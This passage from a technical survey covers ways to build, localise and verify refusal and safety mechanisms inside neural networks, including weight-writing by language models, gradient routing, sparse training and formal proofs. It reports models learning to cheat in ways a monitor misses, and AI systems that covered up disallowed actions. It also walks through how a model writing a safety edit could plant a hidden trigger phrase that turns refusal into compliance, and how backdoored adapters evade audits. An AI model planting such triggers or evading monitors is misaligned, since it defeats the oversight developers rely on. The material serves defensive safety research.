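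Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested the alternative explanation by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, and Claude correctly identified that its output weights fall into a group of four (the vehicles) and a group of six (the animals). Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs. Claude found the two groups in their new positions, but it misidentified every pair of classes it went on to interpret because it relied on the usual order. It also mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs.

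After Ahmed shuffled all the weights, the model still guessed CIFAR-10, but its confidence fell from 90% to 45%. The model fell to chance in the game test, and the networks' shapes probably explain the difference. All the game networks have the same shape, so shape can't distinguish them, whereas an image classifier with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs suggests CIFAR-10 even without its weights. Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, and he did not test Astra. They still matter for anyone who asks a model where refusal is implemented in a network, since the model could give a plausible answer from the published literature without having found anything.

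### Writing works when there is a program to write

Goworek and colleagues also repeated the writing experiment. Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts. Astra did just as well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it was not copying a network from its training data. However, the networks trained by reinforcement learning were a weak baseline. Another group reports a score of about 679 for a well-tuned one, though that group may have scored the game differently.

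Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's network from the original post are nonzero, and they work like switches. A few neurons track the ball and predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. In other words, Astra designed a small program and compiled it, as Sah did by formula. Every model Goworek and colleagues tested scored higher when it wrote its strategy as ordinary code.

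The method did much worse without a program to compile. Astra's attempts to write a network that recognises handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and normal training gives about 97%. A language model could very probably write the refusal rule's gate, ReLU(x − a), which is far simpler than Breakout. But computing x, the signal that a request asks for a software exploit, is more like recognising a handwritten digit.

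### Precise repair on WeightBench

The benchmark on which Yao compared loop repairs is WeightBench, which Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, built from 42 tasks on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. Its score for an edit is

gain × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c)

where gain is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, D is the loss on unrelated tests, and u and c are the shares of the editing and computing budgets it uses. An edit that achieves half the possible improvement, costs 10% on unrelated tests, and uses the whole editing budget and half the computing budget scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.34.

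| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Writing from zero | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Repairing a fault | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's repair score excludes the four loop tasks, which the model did not attempt. Opus scored above zero on three of them and Sonnet on one. Marasini and colleagues report that no model came close to matching a gradient-trained fix when repairing a language model.

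The scores are lower bounds. Runs that the benchmark's monitoring flagged for possible cheating count as zero until someone reviews them, and nobody has yet. This affects 11 of Opus's 77 runs. In half of the tasks, the reference solution used information that the models did not have, so some repairs may be very hard to find from the weights alone.

The last row of the table matters most for safety. Its tasks mix edits that are difficult but possible with edits that need knowledge the network never had, which a model should decline to make. The Claude models did no better than guessing. If a developer asked one of them to strengthen refusal of legal opinions in a network that cannot tell a legal opinion from a legal fact, the model might well return an edit instead of a warning.

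### Uses for a safety circuit

None of these studies reports a model writing a refusal circuit. Takehi and colleagues came closest to a safety behaviour, but they tested whether Astra could detect a sycophantic copy of Gemma 3, not whether it could write a circuit. Astra failed when it had only the weights. Once it could see the model's attention patterns, it identified the sycophantic copy in all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight. WeightBench includes a task to repair sycophancy and another to move a working logic circuit into a larger language model, but Marasini and colleagues publish only averages for each kind of task.

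The loop repair nevertheless carries over to refusal fairly directly. Chu and colleagues' refusal direction is also a difference between two averages. An engineer could replace the looping tokens in Barry's program with tokens from unauthorised requests for exploits, and the productive tokens with tokens from permitted requests. The program would then require v·h to be large and positive for the unauthorised requests and close to zero for the permitted ones. If the solution still violated many of these conditions, the engineer would know before editing anything that those neurons do not separate the two kinds of request.

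Yao's method adds a way to limit off-target effects. It can choose an edit that reads along a direction orthogonal to the activations of a set of protected texts, so the edit leaves the layer's output on those texts exactly unchanged. This protection extends to any input whose activations are linear combinations of the protected ones, but many inputs fall outside that set.

A language model would propose which layers to edit, write the contrasting pairs of prompts and suggest how to connect the gate to its inputs. These proposals are quick to produce, and an engineer can test each one. Having the model write the complete weights makes sense only for small, exact parts such as the gate, or for small controllers. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), for example, a language model wrote the network that steers a real tractor.

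### Trusting the model that writes the weights

A model that writes part of a safety mechanism could make a mistake or deliberately leave a way around it. The second possibility is plausible, since Lindsey cited AI systems that had tried to cover up disallowed actions as one reason for Anthropic's change of priorities.

A rank-one edit like Astra's leaves a little room for hidden content. Suppose an edit adds v·h along the refusal direction, and an unauthorised request gives v·h = 6. If the rest of the model contributes −4, the total is 2 and the model refuses. Now suppose the writer also puts a weight of −3 in v on a neuron whose activation is 5 when a rare phrase appears and 0 otherwise. The phrase adds −15, so the total falls to −13 and the model complies. Any test that doesn't use the phrase gives the same result as before.

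Audits by Goworek and colleagues suggest that another model would probably not find such a trigger by reading the weights. They gave Astra pairs of adapters (small sets of added weights, like those LoRA produces) for Qwen3.5-0.8B. One adapter in each pair gave the model a harmless personality, and the other made it lie or run a scam. Astra picked out the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in a hundred. When the malicious adapter instead contained a backdoor, which made the model insert malicious links or refuse everything after a keyword, Astra was right in 13 of 32 cases at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one. It never identified a keyword or what the keyword did, even though an adapter contains every change made to the model. Astra could not run code in these tests. A developer's auditor would do better with tools, though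 it is unclear how much.

Small circuits written from scratch are much easier to check. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate Astra's Breakout network back into Python without running the network. Both models' programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that cannot write a strong Breakout network, also translated it without error. A developer could therefore check a stronger model's work with a weaker model that they trust more, and reject any circuit that the weaker model can't turn into a readable program.

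The safest way to edit a language model is probably to let the writing model propose the edit and have a fixed procedure calculate the weights. If the developer chooses the labelled examples and runs the linear program, the proposing model has no direct way to slip in the extra neuron. Barry's limit of eight neurons per layer also means there are only 16 neurons to check, compared with 128 in Astra's edit, so a person could look up what each one responds to. This protection weakens if the proposing model also writes or labels the examples.

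Developers may struggle to keep such models out of the process. Goworek and colleagues acknowledge that Opus 5.5 and Astra, from the model families they were evaluating, wrote most of the code for their study, and that nobody has independently reviewed it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that edits itself in a Python session. A model with that access could also edit the circuit meant to constrain it, so the developer would need to deny the model write access to its weights and compare the deployed file with an approved copy.

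## Training a model so that a function has a known place

A calculated circuit can only follow rules someone has written down, so it cannot learn from examples to recognise a request for a software exploit. In several other methods, the model learns the mechanism during training, and engineers choose which weights the mechanism may use.

### A reserved block and a general block

Gradient masking divides a model's weights into a small reserved block F and a general block R that holds everything else. In ordinary training, every example moves every weight a small step against its gradient. Gradient masking multiplies each block's step by a number that depends on the example:

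new R = R − η × m_R × (gradient for R)

new F = F − η × m_F × (gradient for F)

Here η is the step size. An m of 1 lets the example change that block, and an m of 0 prevents it.

Suppose an engineer wants everything the model learns about a hazardous topic to end up in F. A toy model has one weight in each block, r and f, and outputs r + f on this topic. The correct output is 1 and the error is ½(r + f − 1)², so the gradient with respect to each weight is r + f − 1. Both weights start at 0, and η is 0.5.

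| Training | r | f | Output after deleting f |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two masked steps | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Two masked steps, then one unlabelled example | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

Ordinary training splits the knowledge between f and r, so deleting f leaves half of it in r. With masking, r learns nothing. In the last row, the model is trained on an unlabelled hazardous example, which updates both weights. Because f already supplies most of the answer, there is little left to learn, and only 0.125 leaks into r. If the unlabelled example had come first, 0.5 would have leaked.

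Deleting F should also leave the model's other abilities intact. Researchers therefore switch F off for some of the general examples, which trains R to work without it.

### From gradient routing to selective gradient masking

The method began with Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. To find the gradient at a component v, a training program adds up contributions from every component u that uses v's output. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a number α, which the engineer sets separately for each example:

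routed gradient at v = sum over u of α × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting an α to 0 stops the example from teaching the network anything through that connection.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilds the pictures from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A second network, given only the half for 5 to 9, could rebuild those digits but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

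Cloud and colleagues then trained a language model with 303 million weights, in which training on the word "California" updated only the weights that write to one chosen entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, adding a number to that entry made the model write about California. The entry also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not restricted training on those words. They call this absorption, meaning that once one region of the network holds part of a topic, related examples tend to add to that region even without labels.

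*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) developed selective gradient masking, the version in the toy example. This method calculates all the gradients normally, then sets those of the general weights to zero. The earlier method by Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the activations, which also changes what the remaining weights learn and leaves some general weights unprotected.

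Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. They labelled articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier. After they deleted these heads and neurons, the model was worse at predicting biology text than a model trained without the biology articles, when the two performed equally well on other subjects. The deleted parts had probably absorbed some of the biology in articles on other topics. The method needed 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same performance on general text.

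To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They withheld the labels from a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabeled text had leaked. Smaller models leaked more than larger ones, and in the largest model tested this way, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the labels missing.

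This is encouraging, but Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because the two share few words. Removing Spanish also harmed the model's remaining abilities more than removing biology did. With 1% of the labels missing, the model's English only matched that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several topics at once and to models with up to 5 billion weights in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. One model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed nearly as much ability in its topic as never training on that topic, while general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. When the researchers removed the labels from half of all data, deleting a module isolated the topic better than filtering the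 data did.

One training run with four modules gives sixteen versions of a model. However, Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text. They have yet to work out how to train such a model to follow instructions, and models usually learn to refuse requests during that stage of training.

### Diverting reward hacking into an adapter

Labels cause a further problem in reinforcement learning. If developers penalise every cheating answer that the monitor detects, the model may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor does not detect. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, do not change the reward and use the monitor only to decide which weights learn from an answer. Their method, GRAFT, freezes a finished model and adds two adapters, a general one and a reserved one, each made up of extra neurons in every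 layer.

- An answer that the monitor flags updates only the reserved adapter, with double the usual gradient.
- Any other answer updates both adapters.
- Answers from a separate task that offers no chance to cheat update only the general adapter, while the reserved one is off.

Without the doubling, a flagged answer would receive about half the reinforcement of an unflagged one, because it changes one adapter instead of two. The monitor would in effect penalize flagged answers, and training would again favor avoiding detection.

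In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code, and it also returned the test that checked its solution. It could cheat by making the test pass automatically, which the monitor detected. It could also remove the rule that each number must be used once or replace the puzzle with an easier one, and the monitor detected neither.

| Version | Answers that cheat (%) |
|---|---|
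| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7 |
| Trained with a penalty for detected cheating | about 26 |
| Both adapters trained on everything, one deleted | about 22 |
| GRAFT, reserved adapter deleted | 1.6 |

The penalty eliminated the first trick, but the model learned to remove the rule instead. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. The GRAFT model also solved more puzzles honestly than before training. The gain was about 16 percentage points according to the paper's text, but one of its tables implies 19.

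This experiment provides little evidence about absorption, however. With the reserved adapter switched on, the model used the first trick in up to 38% of its answers and never used the others, probably because it was already earning the reward. Few undetected tricks reached the general adapter.

Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, on six simple tasks. In some of these, undetected cheating continued throughout training. In one task, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor could not detect "indeed". A model trained with a penalty learned to say "indeed" constantly, while GRAFT suppressed both the detectable and the undetectable words. Even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the cheating it could recognise, GRAFT models cheated less than penalised ones, though they often did worse at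 the task.

The method failed under one pattern of gaps in the labels. On an addition task, when Ward and colleagues swapped the words that the monitor could detect with those it could not, the final model cheated about 60% of the time. A developer would not know in advance which pattern applies, because nobody can list the tricks that a monitor misses.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

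Selective gradient masking has to start before the model learns the hazardous material. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move knowledge that a model already has. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, whose neurons already sit in separate experts:

1. They add eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts that hazardous text uses much more often than general text does.
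2. They train the model on hazardous text, which updates only the new experts, and on general text, which updates only the old ones.
3. They train the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and general tokens to the old ones.
4. They delete the new experts.
5. They run a cleanup, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction.

The method needs text labeled by sorting it into two collections, one hazardous and one general. The main experiments do not test what happens when some hazardous text is in the general collection instead.

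The table shows results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores 25%.

| Version | Hazardous biology (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| Cleanup only, nothing moved | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| Same, with the new experts put back | 80.8 | 80.1 |

Deleting the experts left most of the hazardous knowledge in place. The cleanup alone removed more of it and preserved general knowledge better. Jin and colleagues report a general-knowledge loss of less than 3 points, but they are comparing the last two rows. Compared with the original model, the loss is 5.2 points, mostly in biology and health subjects.

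The new experts hold the knowledge, since putting them back restores almost all of it. In another model, deleting the new experts lowered the score by 15 points, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts barely changed it. But gradient masking only controls where new learning goes. The old experts, the attention heads and other shared parts already contained some of the knowledge, and REX has to rely on the old experts forgetting it. The benefit of moving the knowledge first shows mainly when someone fine-tunes the model later.

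### Forcing circuits to be small

Weight-sparse training makes a function's circuit small enough to find, although engineers still cannot choose where it forms. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used to train the OpenAI models that contain the quotation-mark circuit. After every training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it kept half of a matrix containing 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the last two would become zero. The program keeps fewer weights as training goes on, until about 1 in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models.

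Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model cannot easily spread one concept over many neurons. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* points out that this is also a straightforward way to ensure a model has no interference weights.

Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple programming tasks while everything outside the circuit was held at its average value. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The circuit's four central components have 41 connections, so an engineer would have to check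 32 more to learn what else might affect them.

Another circuit predicts whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, and an attention head averages the marks over all the tokens so far. A second head then predicts two brackets if the average is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, for example, the circuit is right for both kinds of list after ten tokens, because a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2.

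Gao and colleagues predicted from this design how the model would fail. If the nested list is 20 tokens long, its average falls to 0.1 and it looks like a simple list. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment makes a simple list look nested. The complete model made both mistakes. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on the long lists, which suggests that they use a similar method. If a refusal circuit were this easy to read, engineers could work out, before an attacker did, which harmful requests would get past it.

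*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reproduces the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the small circuits differ from the model's true computation. Gao and colleagues themselves say that holding components outside the circuit at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

A more immediate obstacle is that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable ordinary ones.

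Some of the remaining weights are also hard to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports an automated method that could explain up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights that strongly affect predictions, compared with at most 3% in ordinary models.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside a finished ordinary model and connected the two before every attention and MLP layer with bridges, which translate each model's activations into the other's. Training rewarded predictions that matched the ordinary model's when a run started in one model and continued in the other.

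An engineer can then find a signal in the sparse model, change it, and carry the change over to the ordinary one. When Gao and colleagues did this with the signal for quotation mark type, the ordinary model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers.

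They suggest training a bridged model on a narrow range of text, such as refusals or deception, which would need less computing power than explaining everything a model does. In the running example, this might reveal a readable version of x, but an engineer would still have to check that the ordinary model computes x in the same way. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses a separate method without bridges and reports making GPT-2's attention sparse through further training. The attention patterns that mattered afterwards only partly matched the original ones, though more than chance would explain.

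### Removing a hazard and installing a safeguard

Most experiments that choose where a function forms do so to delete it. A safety mechanism has to stay and control the rest of the model. This is harder because engineers must show that nothing in the rest of the network bypasses the mechanism, whereas removing a hazard requires showing that little of it exists outside the chosen block.

Gradient masking does not provide this, and part of the procedure works against it. Running general examples with the reserved block switched off teaches the rest of the model to work without that block. This is useful if the block will later be deleted, but it could teach the model to ignore a safeguard placed in the block.

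An engineer could leave that part out and let refusal examples update only a reserved block. The refusal signal g would then form in a known place. But this masking doesn't change s, the contribution of everything else, so a jailbreak that lowers s far enough would still succeed. Putting all the refusals in one block would also let anyone with the weights remove them in one step.

Few experiments put a protective function in a chosen place and keep it there. C-Δθ confines refusal training to chosen weights, but on one of its two test models, training the weights that scored lowest for refusal worked almost as well. *SafeDepth* (2026) comes closer to a mechanism that governs the rest of the model. It uses a router that selects which layers to run for each token. When the router's choices lead to an unsafe answer, *SafeDepth* reverses them at one layer for the whole prompt and generates the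 answer again. If the new answer is safe, it tries reversing the choice for one token at a time, to find a single change that is enough to make the answer safe. It then trains only the router, to make such changes more likely.

The protective training is therefore in a known place, and it affects everything the model computes afterwards. But the router can only select among computations the model already has, so it cannot produce a refusal if no selection of them would. Anyone who controls the model could also bypass the router by running every layer. Some of the unsafe answers may have come from skipping layers, in which case the training partly repairs damage that the router caused.

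Attempts to find a protective function after training have had modest results by comparison. *Imprint Reader* (2026) reports setting 0.5% of the rows in Qwen3-14B's weight matrices to zero. Refusals rose from 57.9% to 64.1% when the rows were chosen to strengthen safety, and fell to 55.4% when they were chosen to weaken it. These changes are too small to suggest that those rows control refusal.

The best hint that training can leave a safeguard in a chosen place comes from a GRAFT experiment meant to remove cheating. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of programming work, half of which contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating. They then deleted the reserved adapter and gave the model 99 new tasks with a prompt telling it to cheat. The model never cheated, while the original Qwen3-32B and a version fine-tuned only on honest work each cheated on about 30%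 of the tasks.

Deleting an adapter cannot by itself make a model more honest than it was before the adapter was added. One possible explanation for the extra honesty is that the general adapter learned to counteract cheating. The labelled examples pushed the reserved adapter strongly towards cheating, but most of the other examples were honest, so the general adapter had to push the other way, and that push would have remained after the deletion. An engineer could check this by measuring whether the two adapters write in opposite directions. Even then, the evidence would come from a single training run. Ward and colleagues also note that a model that ignores an instruction to cheat is failing to follow instructions.

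When the danger lies in specialised knowledge, developers may not need to install a safeguard. A company could run a model like that of Roland and colleagues with the cybersecurity module switched on only for authorised users. The server would supply a, as in the running example, and nothing would have to compute x while the model runs, because developers would already have labelled the specialised material for training. A jailbreak cannot bring out knowledge that is absent, although users could still supply it in the prompt. But writing an exploit also takes ordinary programming skill, which a general assistant has to keep. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model, and it acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

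## Testing whether the circuit secures the property

A developer who has edited, calculated or trained a refusal circuit still has to find out whether the model refuses everything it should. This takes five tests, the first on a few neurons and the last on the whole network. A circuit can pass the first four and still fail the last.

| What the test should show | Method | What a pass leaves open |
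|---|---|---|
| The circuit computes its rule | Set its inputs by hand and read its output | Whether those inputs track real requests |
| It is sufficient for refusal | Switch it on in a run where it was off | Whether a different prompt could overpower it |
| It is necessary for refusal | Switch it off in a run where the model refused | Requests that the model never refused |
| It stays inactive elsewhere | Run many permitted requests | Kinds of input missing from the sample |
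| No other route leads to the forbidden output | Search for forbidden requests that the model answers | Whatever the search did not try |

### From the rule to the behaviour

The first test can cover every combination when the conditions are yes-or-no. A rule with 20 such conditions has 1,048,576 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. The gate in the running example, ReLU(x − a), has only four to check, plus the intermediate values that real signals take.

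Engineers can measure sufficiency and necessity with activation patching in both directions. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, did this for hazardous knowledge. They paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and scored how strongly the model favoured the correct answer. For each component they then calculated

C = (drop in score when the hazardous run gets the harmless activation) + β × (rise in score when the harmless run gets the hazardous activation)

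The first term measures necessity, the second measures sufficiency, and β sets their relative importance. If the score falls from 5 to 2 in the hazardous run and rises from 1 to 2 in the harmless run, then with β = 1 the total is 3 + 1 = 4. This component is largely necessary but produces little of the effect alone. Someone testing a safety circuit should report the two terms separately, because low sufficiency means the circuit can't force a refusal, while low necessity may only mean the model has another way to refuse.

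The top 20% of components accounted for 47% to 58% of the total effect, depending on the model, and the top 40% for 70% to 79%. The rest was spread across many components with small individual effects. Editing up to 1% of Qwen3-8B's parameters reduced its accuracy on hazardous questions to 41.2%, and editing up to 5% reduced it only to 38.8%, still above the 25% expected from guessing.

### What a clean test run proves

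The fourth test is statistical. If a circuit wrongly activates on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20. Sah's arithmetic and logic circuits did not activate on any of 11,134 inputs outside their scope. If the trials were independent, the bound is 3/11,134, or about 0.027%. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that allows up to about 2,700 false activations daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a false activation.

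The bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, and only if the trials are independent. If the 11,134 inputs came from 50 templates, and the circuit treats every input from a template alike, there are effectively 50 trials and the bound rises to about 6%.

An engineer can use the same formula for missed refusals, but it gives no bound for prompts that an attacker chooses. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past the circuit. A random test of 11,134 phrasings would find no failures 99% of the time. An attacker who tried a million random phrasings would have a 63% chance of finding one that works. Automated attacks such as GCG do much better than random guessing because they use the model's gradients to improve each attempt.

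### Why ablation cannot show coverage

The fifth test is the hardest because the other four provide little evidence about its result. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 unauthorised requests for software exploits. When an engineer switches the circuit off, the model answers all 950. The circuit was therefore necessary for every refusal, which is a perfect result on the ablation test. But the model answered the other 50 requests even with the circuit on, and the ablation test left them out because there was no refusal to remove.

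An ablation test starts from cases in which the circuit worked, so it cannot show coverage, that is, that nothing bypasses the circuit. Showing that the other routes were inactive during testing is not enough either, because of self-repair.

Attack tests come closer to showing whether the circuit secures the property, because they are direct searches for failures. A successful attack proves that the circuit's coverage is incomplete. If every attack fails, the developer knows only that the circuit withstood those attacks at that level of effort, and a better attack may succeed later.

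### Knowledge that seemed to be gone

Developers can train a model to forget a dangerous subject, which is called unlearning, and they usually judge the result by the model's score on questions about that subject. A safety claim can pass this test and still be wrong. In a November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

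Shone and Dunlap tested 23 models on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. On the standard test, which asks the model to pick A, B, C or D, some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. A second test left out the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. These figures come from a Chinese press report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

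The standard score didn't reveal this because it records only the final choice. A model that has learned to pick answer letters badly on questions about hacking gets the same score as one that knows nothing about hacking.

In the neuron comparison, models trained with four of the methods seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers and then suppress it just before the output. A group of neurons that are active on all text had activations 3 to 50 times stronger after training, or hundreds of times stronger with a method called TAR. In several models, restoring a few dozen of the model's about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

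With the backdoor-like methods, text about cybersecurity disrupted the rest of the computation. Unlearning also shifted the models' activations on security questions in a common direction. With K-FADE and CUT, the right answer ranked first only 32% to 47% of the time, so much of the knowledge seemed to be gone even on the second test. When Shone and Dunlap removed that single direction, the figure rose to between 72% and 84%.

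Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports a similar gap in a controlled study. Standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten specific information, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested that it had not.

A refusal circuit is supposed to withhold knowledge that the model still has, so finding that knowledge in the model would not show that the circuit had failed. The unlearning results are still relevant because changing the question format was enough to bypass many of the mechanisms. A developer who tests a refusal circuit in only one format may likewise miss that other formats bypass it.

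Neuron readings also helped in a blind audit of 58 models with hidden behaviours. One model had learned to bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027, which the audit's prompts never mentioned. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the hidden behaviour in 40% of its audits when it could see only the models' outputs, in 61% when it could also push a model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and in 75% when it had neuron readings as well. The gain is large, although Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the answers. Even with neuron readings, it got a quarter of the audits wrong, on models that researchers had chosen because they knew what was hidden in them.

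### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated set, rather than testing a sample of inputs. The simplest method is range analysis, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose x lies between 0.8 and 1, and a lies between 0 and 0.1. Then x − a lies between 0.7 and 1, so the gate's output is at least 0.7 for all of the infinitely many inputs in that set.

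*AI Safety via Static Analysis* (2026), by the programmer Samuel Gélineau (gelisam), applies range analysis to a small network that learns a parity task (deciding between odd and even). The network gets nearly every input right, but each training run leaves a few mistakes in different places. Gélineau displays the inputs as a grid and requires the top row to have no mistakes. Range analysis can rule out mistakes across the whole row, including rare ones that spot checks would usually miss.

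The analysis takes time proportional to the number of weights, because it doesn't search for individual mistakes. It may reject a safe network, but it never accepts an unsafe one. Retraining until the analysis accepted a network did not work, so Gélineau changed the procedure to train for accuracy and the safety property together.

Exact methods avoid false rejections but can take far longer. Each ReLU is either on or off, and if the input range leaves 30 of them undecided, there can be about a billion combinations to check. Each additional undecided ReLU can double that number.

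gelisam reports that attention causes a different problem by making the calculated ranges uselessly wide. One reason is that range analysis records only that each of a head's attention weights is between 0 and 1, not that they add up to 1. If a head reads two tokens that each carry the value 1, its output is exactly 1, but the calculated range is 0 to 2. With 100 tokens, the range is 0 to 100. The funding proposal *Fine-tuning a coding model to bypass the difficulty of verifying attention layers* suggests training a language model to translate weights into code that is easier to analyse.

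*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces simple ranges with a more flexible geometric shape that preserves the constraint that attention weights add up to 1. The method can then certify, for example, that the same few tokens receive the most attention under every perturbation up to a given size. For a refusal circuit, this would extend a finding about one prompt to a small neighbourhood around it. But a reworded prompt has different tokens, so it will usually fall outside that neighbourhood.

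Another option is to use a type of network that is easier to verify. In a logic-gate network, every neuron takes two bits and applies one of the 16 possible logical operations to them. One of these is "A and not B", so the refusal rule needs a single neuron. *Weightless Networks for Verification and Control* (Lampert, 2026) describes how to train such networks. During training, each neuron is a weighted mixture of all 16 operations, and afterwards it keeps only the one with the largest weight.

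The finished network is one long logical formula. An engineer adds the negation of the desired property and gives the result to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If no such values exist, the property holds for every input. One such property is that two people who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as ethnic group, get the same decision whenever the network is confident enough. The experiments used tables of 7 to 16 features, such as credit records, and networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates. In the worst case the solver's work grows exponentially, but Lampert says the approach works if the networks are reasonably small.

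### Proofs built from an explanation

If researchers know how a network works, they may be able to prove something about it without checking every case. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this on transformers with one layer and one attention head, trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The trained models give a number about 3.4 times more weight in attention for each increase of one in its value, then copy the number that received the most attention.

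There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could also check them all by brute force. The table compares brute force with proofs that rely on parts of the explanation. Its figures are averages over 151 models.

| Proof | Proved accuracy (%) | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92 | 140 trillion |
| Treat the network's three paths separately | 95.3 | 34 million |
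| Also use how attention and copying work | 70.2 | 2 million |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first and loses less than five points. The third cuts the number of calculations by a further factor of 16 but loses 25 points. The models' real accuracy is the same in every row, and the proofs get weaker because the explanation is incomplete. A proof must use the most damaging values for the unexplained parts, rather than the average values an ordinary ablation would use.

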